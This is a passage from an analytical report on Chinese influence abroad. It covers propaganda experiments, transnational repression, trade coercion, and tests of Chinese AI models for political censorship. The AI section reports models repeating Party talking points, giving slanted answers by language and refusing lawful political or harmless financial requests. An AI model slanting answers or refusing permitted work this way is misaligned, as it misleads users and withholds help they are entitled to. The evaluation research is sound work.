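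The American and Chinese videos did about equally well when measured against how much support each could have gained. The American videos raised support for the American system by only 8 points, but 84 per cent of the control group already preferred it, so they could have gained 16 at most. They achieved half of their possible gain (8 / 16), while the Chinese videos achieved about 45 per cent of theirs (38 / 84).

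When people saw one video from each country, support for China's system rose by 6 points. This suggests that the Chinese message was somewhat more persuasive, but that the competing message removed most of its effect. Part of the drop may come from showing one Chinese video instead of two. SCCEI also says that this group preferred China's model on average, which seems inconsistent with a 6-point rise from 16 per cent.

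Many respondents may not have known what they were choosing. *Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco 2023) reports that 43 per cent of the control group thought China had a democratic political system and 48 per cent thought its citizens had a right to free speech. The survey also did not ask people to choose between China's system and their own, so if a Kenyan respondent preferred the Chinese system because it builds railways, that is little evidence of whether she would give up her vote.

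The researchers also surveyed people right after they watched the videos, when they could remember the message and perhaps guess the survey's purpose. The results therefore can't show whether anyone still held the new opinion a month later or acted on it. Outside the experiment, most people never watch CGTN, and they hear about China from many other sources. The Pew surveys that Mazzocco discusses show opinions of China worsening between 2005 and 2018, even as Beijing spent heavily on its image.

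The experiment is still good evidence that an argument for competent autocracy can appeal to people outside China, which many observers had doubted. It also makes exposure to competing arguments more important. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Testing the Limits* (2026) says that local groups now have to do more to defend democracy in countries where American and European support once helped. If fewer people hear the case for democracy, real audiences will look more like the group that saw only Chinese videos.

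Even a lasting change of opinion would not by itself change a regime. Politicians would have to turn it into votes or decrees, and then overcome courts, armies and rivals that have reasons to resist.

### Whether trained officials change anything

The most useful evidence would show whether Chinese courses led the officials who attended them to change their countries' laws or institutions, but no study published up to 2026 appears to provide it. Yau chose not to assess effectiveness. Greitens and colleagues call the impact of police training "largely unknown", and Wurl writes that the Tanzanian school's effect on policy is "not yet fully traceable".

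Freedom House noted in 2018 that Vietnam had introduced a cybersecurity law very like China's about a year after Vietnamese officials attended a Chinese training course. The timing suggests that the course may have influenced the law, but Vietnam was already a one-party state that jailed bloggers, and its officials could have read China's law without taking the course. Beijing also tends to train people who are already friendly or interested, so simply comparing trained and untrained officials would exaggerate the effect of the training.

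A better study would compare officials who attended with similar officials who were equally keen to attend but missed out for an unrelated reason. The pandemic may have created such a group when it halted most police training in 2020. Researchers would need the names of those who had expected to go, and Beijing has little reason to release them.

The ruling parties of South Africa and Tanzania have both sent members to the Tanzanian school since 2022, but they have behaved very differently. South Africa's lost its parliamentary majority in 2024, accepted the result and formed a coalition with rivals. In Tanzania, the authorities charged the main opposition leader with treason and kept his party out of the October 2025 election. Two countries can't settle whether the school influences how parties govern, and it might still have made Tanzania's ruling party a little bolder. But South Africa's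 courts and voters could punish a party that tried to stay in power by force, while Tanzania's ruling party had already dominated the state for decades when Chinese teachers arrived.

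## Interpreting pressure on critics and governments abroad

Beijing uses courses and videos to try to win foreigners over, but it also tries to silence people in other countries. This pressure is risky for Beijing. It has led to arrests, sanctions and angry foreign governments, so the people and subjects Beijing singles out are probably the ones it cares about most.

### How Beijing reaches people abroad

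Much of the pressure passes through relatives in China. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, and its media partners interviewed 105 people in 23 countries whom Chinese authorities had targeted. Half said police or state security officers had intimidated and questioned their relatives, in several cases within hours of a protest abroad. Sixty believed someone was following or watching them, 22 reported threats or assaults by supporters of the Party, and 19 reported suspicious emails or hacking attempts. The journalists sought out victims, so these figures show which methods are common but not how many emigrants face them.

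Chinese police can reach a fugitive's relatives in China without crossing a border. An official quoted in ICIJ's *China relied on extrajudicial means to force thousands of fugitives to repatriate* compared a fugitive to a kite: "the body is overseas but the thread is inside China". Xu Jin, a former city official from Wuhan whom China accused of taking bribes, was living in New Jersey. In 2017 Chinese agents flew his elderly father to the United States to persuade Xu to return. The next year two men left a note at Xu's house saying that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and spent ten years in prison.

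Other methods need the help of the country where the target lives. In February 2025 Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men back to China after detaining them for more than a decade, although other countries had offered to take them. A Thai deputy minister said returning them avoided "retaliation from China", according to Freedom House's latest report on the subject, *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026). Local police also shield Xi from protesters. ICIJ (2025) found that they infringed protesters' rights on at least seven of his 31 foreign trips between 2019 and 2024, often by detaining activists on spurious grounds.

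Beijing has also used Interpol, through which national police forces share information. Member countries can request red notices, which are alerts about wanted people, and 45 staff review more than 10,000 of these a year. ICIJ's *Escalating efforts* says China used red notices in the past against Uyghur campaigners and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Party banned in 1999. China was not behind any of the 11 incidents that Freedom House linked to Interpol in 2025, but this is weak evidence that China has stopped, because most abuse goes unrecorded. GYH (2026), a law firm, points out that Interpol's appeals body found 322 cases in 2024 in which data broke the rules or a country refused to help check it.

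*Patrol and Persuade* (2022), a report by the human rights organisation Safeguard Defenders, used public Chinese sources to identify at least 102 unofficial police stations in 53 countries. It found that some had helped persuade people to return to China. Beijing described the stations as service centres where volunteers helped Chinese citizens with paperwork such as driving licences. The same office could have done both. At least 12 countries opened investigations, and in December 2024 one of two men charged over a station in Manhattan pleaded guilty to conspiring to act as a Chinese agent.

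Hong Kong also pursues critics abroad. The security law that Beijing imposed in 2020 covers acts that foreigners commit outside the city. Since 2023 Hong Kong's police have offered rewards of up to HK$1 million (about $128,000) for help in arresting exiles. They had named 19 people by the end of 2024, and in July 2025 they added 15 more, with smaller rewards, over an unofficial "Hong Kong Parliament" that activists had set up abroad. The police are unlikely to arrest anyone in London or Washington, but the warrants make travel dangerous and expose relatives to punishment. In 2025 prosecutors charged the father of Anna Kwok, a wanted activist in Washington, over an attempt to withdraw money from an insurance policy in her name, and a court convicted him in February 2026.

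### What the counts include

Freedom House keeps the most complete count of transnational repression. It recorded 126 new incidents in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014, by 54 governments. The Congressional Research Service's *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy* (2026) attributes 319 of the 1,375 incidents, or about 23 per cent, to China, compared with 160 to Turkey and 100 to Russia.

These figures include only direct, physical incidents, such as assaults, abductions and unlawful deportations. Freedom House's *Transnational Repression* (2022) counts a detention only if it lasts more than 12 hours and the person's home government requested it. The count excludes threats to relatives, surveillance and hacking, although these made up most of what ICIJ's interviewees described. Freedom House believes its cases are only a small fraction of the true number.

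The coders also judge whether a government was responsible. They give one point each for an existing campaign against the person or their group, a clear political motive, and a clear way of carrying out the act. A case can therefore receive the full score without direct evidence of an order from Beijing. This rule is sensible for secret activity, but it means some cases rest on inference.

These rules can determine whether a case like that of Abdulhakim Idris counts. Idris, an American citizen who runs a Uyghur research centre, flew to Malaysia in 2026 to launch a book about the repression of Uyghurs. Immigration officers held him for more than 15 hours and then deported him. He told ICIJ that a local contact had confirmed Chinese pressure. If the coders accept that claim, the case should count, but it would not have counted as a detention if the officers had sent him home after ten hours.

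China's total is also a poor guide to short-term trends. Freedom House's *Ten Findings from Ten Years of Data on Transnational Repression* attributed 272 incidents to China up to 2024, so the total rose by 47 in the next report. The 40 men whom Thailand deported probably explain most of that rise. (Freedom House also seems to have added some older cases, so the two totals are not strictly comparable.)

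Tajikistan has only about 10 million people but 94 recorded incidents, a rate per head roughly 40 times China's. Yet few people think it is trying to spread its political system. Governments without global ambitions also target their exiles, so China's targeting of exiles is weak evidence that it wants to change how other countries are governed.

The much larger numbers from Safeguard Defenders instead count returns to China under two campaigns to recover fugitives, Fox Hunt and Sky Net. *Chasing Fox Hunt*, by Harth and Chen, reports that the Party's anti-corruption agency claimed more than 12,000 such returns from over 120 countries between 2014 and 2023. Harth and Chen found individual accounts of 283 returns outside the courts in Chinese official sources. In other sources, they found 49 people whom China had forced back and 38 who had avoided being forced back.

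Most of the people in the official accounts faced accusations of corruption or other financial crimes, which Harth and Chen couldn't verify. It would be wrong to assume that all 12,000 were dissidents or that all were guilty. The agency also has a reason to exaggerate, since a high number frightens other fugitives. But its written guidance on recovering fugitives lists kidnapping as an available method, which is hard to reconcile with Beijing's frequent calls to respect sovereignty.

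### Beijing's account and foreign courts

China publicises these campaigns at home. *Campaign to bring back graft fugitives bears fruit* (Yang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that authorities brought back 782 corruption fugitives between January and November 2025. Only 61 of them, about 8 per cent, were former Party members or officials, and 36 were on Interpol's red notice list. *Over 880 economic fugitives captured in crackdown on economic crimes* (Yang, 2026) gives a police figure for Fox Hunt from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Some people may be counted in both totals.

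Safeguard Defenders estimate that persuasion accounts for over 90 per cent of forced returns. They quote China's foreign ministry, which called extradition treaties cumbersome and said, "I don't see what is wrong with pressuring criminals to face justice". On political cases, the Chinese embassy in Washington told ICIJ that a few countries and organisations had fabricated the allegations to slander China.

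Beijing can hold both positions because it regards the exiles it pursues as criminals. But its critics can count as criminals too, since Chinese law treats some peaceful political activity as subversion or separatism. Foreign courts also can't rely on Chinese courts to determine whether someone stole money or angered a powerful official.

Foreign investigators have confirmed some of the activity. In April 2025 an American judge sentenced Michael McMahon, a retired New York police sergeant turned private detective who had tracked down Xu Jin, to 18 months in prison. That September a German court gave Jian Guo, a former aide to a far-right member of the European Parliament, four years and nine months for spying for China. He had also gathered information on Chinese dissidents. ICIJ (2026) reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau has corroborated findings that Beijing sponsored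 an espionage campaign against journalists.

The American response has been uneven. In March 2025 Washington sanctioned officials for using Hong Kong's security laws against the 19 exiles, and restricted visas for Thai officials involved in deporting the Uyghurs. But President Trump pardoned McMahon that November, and the Congressional Research Service notes that American intelligence agencies discussed transnational repression in their 2024 threat assessment but not in those for 2025 and 2026. Yana Gorokhovskaia of Freedom House told ICIJ that governments' reputations don't suffer much when they use such repression.

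### Norway, Australia and Lithuania

Beijing also punishes governments and companies, usually through trade. Three disputes with democracies show how its demands vary.

| Country | What set off the dispute | What Beijing did | What Beijing wanted | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2010–2016 | A committee in Oslo gave the Nobel Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, a Chinese dissident in prison | Froze high-level contacts and trade talks, and tightened checks on salmon | Amends for the prize and respect for China's "core interests" | In 2016 Norway promised not to support actions that undermine those interests |
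| Australia, 2020–2024 | The government called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, after years of worsening relations | Restricted imports of barley, wine, coal, beef, lobster and other goods | Changes on 14 published grievances | Australia kept its main policies, and China lifted the restrictions in stages |
| Lithuania, from 2021 | The government let Taiwan open an office under the name "Taiwanese" instead of "Taipei" | Downgraded relations, blocked Lithuanian goods and pressed other countries' companies to drop Lithuanian suppliers | A reversal over the office | Lithuania kept the name for years, but in 2026 its prime minister called the original decision a mistake |

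Beijing punished Norway's government for Liu's Nobel prize, although parliament appoints the Nobel committee and ministers have no say in who wins. The pressure still influenced the government, whose ministers declined to meet the Dalai Lama when he visited in 2014. The 2016 agreement did not change Norway's elections, courts or newspapers, and it did not revoke Liu's prize.

Australia was harder to coerce because its exporters found other buyers for much of their barley and coal. China also spared iron ore, Australia's most valuable export, because Chinese steel mills needed it. Beijing had little trade with Lithuania to cut, since China bought only about 1 per cent of the country's exports, so it put pressure on multinational companies that used Lithuanian parts. This drew the European Union into the dispute.

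None of the three countries gave in quickly, but the punishment may have had more effect on other governments that were watching. Other European governments did not rush to give Taiwan's offices the name Lithuania had allowed. Lithuania's experience may have deterred them, or they may never have wanted to use the name, so the size of the deterrent effect is hard to judge.

Companies tend to give way faster. In 2018 China's aviation regulator told dozens of foreign airlines to stop listing Taiwan as a country, and most changed their websites within months. The same year, Marriott fired an employee in Nebraska who had used a company account to "like" a post by a Tibetan group. Beijing had no authority over the employee, but it could close Marriott's Chinese website, which it did for a week.

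### What the targets have in common

The targets are a better guide to Beijing's aims than the number of incidents. According to ICIJ, Uyghurs were the targets in more than 20 per cent of all incidents Freedom House recorded. That would be at least 275 cases, and if China was responsible for all of them, they would make up about 86 per cent of its total. ICIJ found that the people it interviewed had drawn attention by speaking about ethnic minorities, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Falun Gong and other subjects the Party considers taboo.

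The disputes with governments and companies follow a similar pattern. Liu Xiaobo's prize honoured an opponent of one-party rule in China, and the office in Vilnius raised Taiwan's status. An inquiry into Covid-19 could have embarrassed the Party over its handling of the outbreak. In these disputes, Beijing never asked the other country to cancel an election, ban a party or put judges under political control.

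This pressure fits protecting the regime abroad much better than actively promoting or imposing China's political system. Idris could presumably have travelled freely to Malaysia if he had been promoting a book about American elections. If Beijing were mainly trying to convert other countries, we would expect it to sometimes punish governments for becoming more democratic, even when they had said nothing about China. There is no well-known case of this outside territory that China claims.

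The evidence is still consistent with wider aims, since Beijing could not have made Norway adopt one-party rule in 2010 even if it had wanted to. A government that wanted both to silence its critics and to spread its system would start with the critics, who are a more urgent threat and an easier target. Beijing's choice of targets is therefore good evidence of its present priorities but only modest evidence of its eventual aims.

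### How far "touching the Party" can stretch

Beckley and Brands, who expect China to work against democracy abroad, could reply that this distinction is too generous to Beijing, which has already exported part of its system to some people abroad. Deciding what citizens may say and whom a country may shelter is a large part of governing it. A Canadian who keeps quiet about Xinjiang because her mother lives there has a vote and a free press, but on that subject she is little freer to speak than she would be in China.

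Thailand's deportation of the Uyghurs raises the same problem for governments. Thailand had to ignore requests from the UN refugee agency and send people to a country where they were likely to face persecution, though it didn't have to copy any Chinese institution. If governments do this regularly, Beijing's wishes start to override their laws, even if the wording of those laws stays the same.

The phrase "touching the Party" also has no clear limit. In April 2020 Australia proposed an inquiry into a disease that had been unknown five months earlier, and within weeks the subject was sensitive enough to disrupt billions of dollars of trade. Hong Kong's police put bounties on people for taking part in an unofficial parliament with no power.

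In November 2020, the Chinese embassy gave journalists a list of grievances against Australia, which is the best example of how broad the category can be. Some entries covered predictable subjects, such as Australian statements on Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Others objected to Australia's ban on Huawei's 5G equipment, its law against foreign interference and its decisions on foreign investment. Three objected to government funding for a think tank critical of China, to members of parliament who had condemned the Party, and to "unfriendly or antagonistic" media reporting.

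No Australian government could have satisfied the whole list without pressuring parliament and the press. That would have moved Australia towards controls like China's, even if Beijing cared only about its own reputation. Here, as in Rolland's account, protecting the regime abroad starts to become active promotion.

Pressure on critics abroad can also affect elections. In 2021, false stories circulated in Chinese-language media in Canada about Kenny Chiu, a member of parliament who had proposed a register of foreign agents. He lost his seat. A Canadian public inquiry thought the stories might have affected the result in his district, but it could not be certain or prove that Beijing was behind them. If Beijing was responsible, it was trying to remove one critic rather than end Canadian elections, but it still interfered with the voters' choice.

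This reply is strong, but the outcomes still differ. Australians could vote out the government that had offended Beijing, and in 2022 they did, mostly for domestic reasons. The new government repaired relations while keeping the Huawei ban and the law against foreign interference, and China still lifted its trade restrictions. Beijing settled for much less than it had asked for, perhaps because a friendlier tone was enough or because it concluded that it could not get more.

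Demands about particular acts differ from demands about rules. When a consulate asks a university to cancel a lecture, it is trying to stop one event. If Beijing asked a parliament to make insulting China a crime, it would be trying to change how the country is governed, and that change would outlast the dispute. Most of the pressure described here concerns particular acts. More demands about rules would be a warning sign that Beijing's aims were widening, especially if they came with penalties that governments could not absorb.

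### The same aims with cheap enforcement

Transnational repression, which Gorokhovskaia calls "cheap and easy to do", is cheap only compared with other ways of using force abroad. Pursuing Xu took officials, a private detective, a flight for his father and years of effort, and it ended with convictions in an American court. Freedom House recorded 319 incidents over 12 years, or about 27 a year, while some ten million people born in China live abroad. Even if the true number were 20 times higher, only about one in 19,000 of them would face physical repression in a given year.

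Beijing therefore has to concentrate on people who are prominent, have relatives in China or live somewhere with a compliant government. A student in Leeds who criticises Xi to a few hundred followers is usually not worth the effort. AI might eventually make finding and punishing critics almost effortless, and Beijing could then reach her too without any change in its aims.

Foreigners with no ties to China would lose much of their protection as well. Today Beijing has few ways to punish a Norwegian schoolteacher who writes about Tibet. It can restrict imports of Norwegian salmon, but that hurts uninvolved fishermen and angers their government. If she depended on Chinese software for her work or her bank account, Beijing could press the provider to cut off her service without affecting other Norwegians. Her government would find it harder to rally the public over one lost account than over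 damage to an export industry.

If China could enforce its demands at little loss to itself, it would also have fewer reasons to settle disputes. It exempted Australian iron ore from its trade restrictions because it needed the ore, and it accepted Norway's promise after six years in which both sides had lost something. If it needed less from either country, it could wait longer and ask for more. Its first additional demands would probably concern critics, Taiwan and the press, since it already spends money and sacrifices goodwill over them. Norway might keep its parliament, courts and elections, while its newspapers became reluctant to print anything about China that Beijing disliked.

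## Testing whether Chinese AI products and AI diplomacy carry political rules

Chinese AI developers have to follow Chinese political rules, and people all over the world use their models. A chatbot could therefore withhold information from millions of readers without anyone noticing, whereas a newspaper editor knows when Beijing presses the paper to drop a story about Tibet.

The models' answers can help show what kind of influence this is. Developers who slant only the answers about China protect the Party's reputation. If the answers also steer Kenyans or Brazilians towards one-party rule at home, they help spread China's political system, whether or not anyone in Beijing planned it.

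### How the rules reach foreign users

China's main regulation on generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) dates from 2023. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) explain in the Lawfare essay *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* that the regulation requires companies to uphold "core socialist values" and restrict content that could subvert state power, encourage secession or disrupt social order.

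A newer national standard gives companies numerical targets, which Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). Developers must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal or undesirable". They must also test each model with questions from a bank of at least 2,000, covering 31 categories of risk. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the forbidden questions but fewer than 5 per cent of the permitted ones. A related set of test questions lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

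The limit on refusing permitted questions prevents a company from complying by blocking everything political. It can train the model to tell forbidden questions from permitted ones, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It can also put a separate filter on its online service to block certain questions and answers. The filter affects only people who use that service, but every downloaded copy of the model has the same weights.

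A model can also pick up an unintended slant from its training data. Much Chinese-language text online has passed through censorship. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that state media in training data can make models more favourable to the leaders those media promote. This could affect American models too, especially when they answer in Chinese.

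The 2023 regulation covers services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts companies that offer none there. A chatbot available only in Brazil therefore doesn't have to uphold socialist values. But a company that has trained a model for the Chinese market has little reason to build a second one for foreigners, so foreign users often get the same model.

### CAISI's scores for DeepSeek and Kimi

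In September 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Remler (2026) reports in *Red Lines*, published by the Center for a New American Security, that CAISI asked 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in Mandarin and English, and measured what percentage of the Party's talking points appeared in the answers. CAISI ran the models on its own computers, so the scores reflect the models' weights rather than DeepSeek's filters.

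| DeepSeek model | Released | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 9.3% | 0.9% |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 25.7% | 15.9% |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 12% | 5% |

According to Remler, the American models scored between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent. The figures for V3.1 come from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

Remler concludes that Chinese models become more aligned with the Party's ideology with each new release, but DeepSeek's scores don't show a steady trend. The jump from the first R1 to R1-0528 supports the conclusion, but V3.1 came out later and scored less than half as high as R1-0528 in Chinese. In English, the first R1 scored lower than the American models. The scores do show that DeepSeek's models can repeat the Party's line.

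CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a larger set of questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports scores of about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, and very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing these scores directly with the earlier ones. Its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and price.

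The difference between languages is useful evidence about intentions. Spanish and Arabic speakers make up a large part of the developing world, where Rolland expects Beijing to build its sphere of influence. If Beijing were using Kimi to win them over, the model should repeat the Party's line to them at least as often as it does to Chinese speakers. The scores are more consistent with a company that was mainly worried about its own regulator.

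CAISI isn't neutral. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the American commerce secretary presents the results as a comparison with "adversary AI". But researchers outside the US government have also found that Chinese models slant answers about China, although their figures vary widely depending on what they measure.

Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, tested five Chinese chatbots on false claims that Beijing promotes and found that they failed to give accurate information 60 per cent of the time. This rate is much higher than CAISI's scores, partly because NewsGuard chose claims that chatbots were likely to get wrong. It also counted "Taiwan is a part of China" as a false claim, although that is more a dispute over sovereignty than a factual error.

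### Separating filters from weights

ASPI's experiment is especially useful for separating the effects of a company's filters from those of the model itself. Ryan and colleagues chose 160 images on 12 sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and Falun Gong, and added control images. They asked four Chinese models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe each image and explain its likely meaning, using English, Simplified Chinese (the script of mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong).

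The test ran two of the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM, both on each developer's own international service and on an American company's servers. The table shows how often each model answered when the image was sensitive.

| Where the model ran | Qwen | GLM |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's international service | Under 30% | Under 30% on most topics, and never on Party leaders or Uyghur protests |
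| American servers, in English | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| American servers, in Simplified Chinese | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| American servers, in Traditional Chinese | 65% | Nearly 100% |

Filters caused nearly all of GLM's refusals and most of Qwen's. Qwen still refused about a third of the requests in Traditional Chinese on American servers, usually by declining in words instead of returning an error, so those refusals probably came from its weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also suggests that some of the slant is inside the models, because it identifies an internal feature linked to "Chinese government alignment" in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

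A model can answer every question and still repeat the official view, so counting refusals can miss a great deal. When ASPI tested Baidu's model Ernie with a photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London, its English description mentioned that the Chinese government persecutes the group, while its Simplified Chinese description warned the user to resist "cults".

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports a similar problem. Human reviewers read 128 Chinese-language answers to sensitive questions, 32 from each of four models. They found propaganda in 94 per cent of Qwen's answers, 78 per cent of DeepSeek's and none of GLM's; 88 per cent of GLM's answers were accurate. The developers all work under the same rules, so these differences suggest that they have a good deal of freedom in how they comply. In *R1dacted* (2025), an earlier Alibaba model, QwQ-32B, clearly refused only 13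 of 10,030 sensitive prompts (about 0.1 per cent), but that figure doesn't show whether its other answers were honest.

Company filters can also block harmless questions. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 ordinary financial questions on Moonshot's own service, including six about Nintendo, whose annual report contained nothing politically sensitive. It answered all 20 when the researchers sent them through another company. Three DeepSeek models refused five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. But only 18 refusals remained among 23,736 attempts by Chinese models in the final data, so an accountant might use one for months without encountering censorship.

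The problem can be much worse when users ask about politics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether 19 models would help with claims critical of China, many of which appear in mainstream Western reporting. Ten of the models helped with these claims almost as often as with harmless ones. Kimi K3's rate was 64 percentage points lower for the critical claims than for the harmless ones. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 prompts, which can explain at most 27.5 points of that drop, so much of the rest probably came from the model itself.

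### How far others can remove the censorship

A company that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own servers bypasses the developer's filter and can retrain the model to change its answers. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

Another method is to distil a new model from the original's outputs. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that CTGT, an American AI company, distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two using 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. The new model hadn't inherited the censorship. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's answered that the evidence showed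 the state had held them in "internment-type facilities".

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study with the opposite result, in which the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 did pass to models distilled from it. Both results could be right, because a new model may learn different behavior depending on which outputs its developer trains it on. CTGT tested only one pair of models and couldn't say why the censorship disappeared.

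A bank with good engineers can therefore probably remove much of the slant if it knows what to look for, but a student using a free Chinese app can't. A ministry that pays for the developer's hosted service would also keep the filter. Some governments may be happy to keep it, especially if they have good relations with Beijing.

Releasing the weights is modest evidence against a plan to spread ideology, since it lets foreigners remove any politics the developer put in. But most users never change a model's settings, so Beijing could gain influence even if experts can undo the censorship.

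### Petitions in Beijing and Atlanta

Liu and colleagues' experiment is the best test of whether the models apply Chinese political rules to other countries. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as writing a statement or organising a petition campaign. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. One was set in China (in cities such as Beijing), one in a foreign democracy (in cities such as Atlanta), and one in an invented place.

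The models from Chinese developers were substantially more likely to refuse requests about China than requests about the foreign democracy or the invented place, which they treated about equally. They were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people, even in support of the government, than requests to express an opinion. This resembles censorship inside China, where officials tolerate some complaints but worry about crowds.

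If Chinese developers were teaching their models that organised politics is bad everywhere, the models should have been nearly as reluctant to help someone in Atlanta. They were not, which is fairly strong evidence that the censorship protects the Party instead of spreading its methods of rule. The same study found only weak evidence that Chinese models refuse political requests more often in general. The estimated gap with American models was 18.4 percentage points after allowing for other harmful requests, but it disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out two of the American models.

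*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) similarly reports that DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese politicians than about politicians from other regions. Two Russian models had very high refusal rates in Russian, so heavy caution at home isn't unique to China.

The effects sometimes spread beyond Chinese politics. In ASPI's control group of protests unrelated to China, including Black Lives Matter marches and Indian farmers' protests, Qwen answered only 85 per cent of requests on Alibaba's service but all of them on American servers. The filter apparently treated protest itself as sensitive, and so unintentionally carried a Chinese political rule abroad.

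Chinese models' answers about foreign affairs can also be slanted. Asked about the killings in Bucha during Russia's invasion of Ukraine, DeepSeek answered vaguely and added, unprompted, that China had always supported peace, according to an Estonian report described by CEPA, a Washington think tank. A separate audit of seven questions found that some of DeepSeek's Russian-language answers endorsed the Kremlin's claims. Remler cites research in which Qwen3 favoured China when comparing it with other countries but stayed neutral when comparing other countries with each other.

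These examples mostly concern China's reputation and its partners, and they include no answers urging users to abolish elections. However, most of the studies used questions about China, so they could easily have missed a weaker effect elsewhere. A model might help an American organise a petition but give a Kenyan an answer claiming that strong ruling parties bring faster growth. The experiment with Chinese state videos suggests that such a message could persuade people. Researchers could test this better by asking the same models, in Swahili, Spanish and other languages, how a country should choose its leaders, and comparing their answers with those of American models.

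### The Action Plan and a new organisation in Shanghai

Beijing also tries to influence other governments' AI rules. Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and China followed it with a Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025. The same month, it proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

On 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create WAICO. Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Founders Indonesia and Brazil hold competitive elections, so membership doesn't require a political system like China's. Signing usually isn't enough to bring such an agreement into force, and in late November 2026 there seemed to be no public report that this one had taken effect.

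China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as a push to shape AI governance outside the United Nations. But Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says the members promised to uphold the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

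Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, or about 1,000 a year. By comparison, China reported training roughly 33,000 people a year in all subjects between 2013 and 2018. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he wanted to work with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. He also objected to defining national security too broadly in AI, which fits China's dispute with Washington over chips.

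### Sovereignty and free expression

Remler says sovereignty is the organising principle of both the 2023 initiative and the Action Plan. In the initiative, Beijing asked countries to respect one another's sovereignty and obey local laws when supplying AI abroad. It also opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' social systems. Xinhua's account of the WAICO agreement mentions safe, fair and "people-centered" AI, but no censorship requirement.

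Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama think this mild language is misleading. They argue that China is "offering its model as the global template" and that democracies should judge its proposals by how it governs AI at home. They compared the United States, the European Union, Brazil, South Korea, India and China, and ranked China last for protecting free expression in AI. Their argument has some force because, as Remler notes, a Chinese framework from 2025 lists "challenges to existing social order" as a safety risk. A foreign government that agrees to promote safe AI may therefore be agreeing to something vaguer than it realises.

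Defenders of Beijing's approach can reply that sovereignty lets every country set its own rules. Under these principles, Brazil could require chatbots to discuss Tiananmen freely. The Lawfare essay itself criticizes Brazil, the European Union and some American states for already restricting speech for reasons of their own, so if more countries limit what chatbots can say, they won't necessarily be copying China.

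The reply is valid but incomplete, because sovereignty here belongs to governments, not their citizens, as it does in Xi's four Global Initiatives. If Ethiopia's government ordered chatbots to avoid discussing the country's civil war, it could cite sovereignty to reject foreign criticism.

Technical standards could bring other countries' rules closer to China's. Remler says that Chinese guidelines set a target of helping to shape at least 20 international AI standards. Most such standards probably concern engineering, but if China persuaded other countries to adopt its list of 31 risks, they would also be adopting part of its censorship system.

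### Export, protection or commerce

Chinese models spread for commercial reasons, since they are cheap and anyone can download many of them. The restrictions on what they say about China mostly protect the regime, and reach foreigners largely because companies use the same models and filters at home and abroad. This is an unusual way to protect the regime abroad because Beijing often doesn't have to make any decision about foreign users.

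ASPI also found a more deliberate effort. The Chinese state is paying for AI models that work in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated purpose of monitoring and controlling what people say in those languages. Companies have little reason to build these models because the markets are small. Beijing is paying for a political result, so this is better evidence of its aims than another cheap chatbot. ASPI says China also wants to use the technology on speakers of these languages in Belt and Road countries. The people it wants to watch are again those it sees as a threat to its rule.

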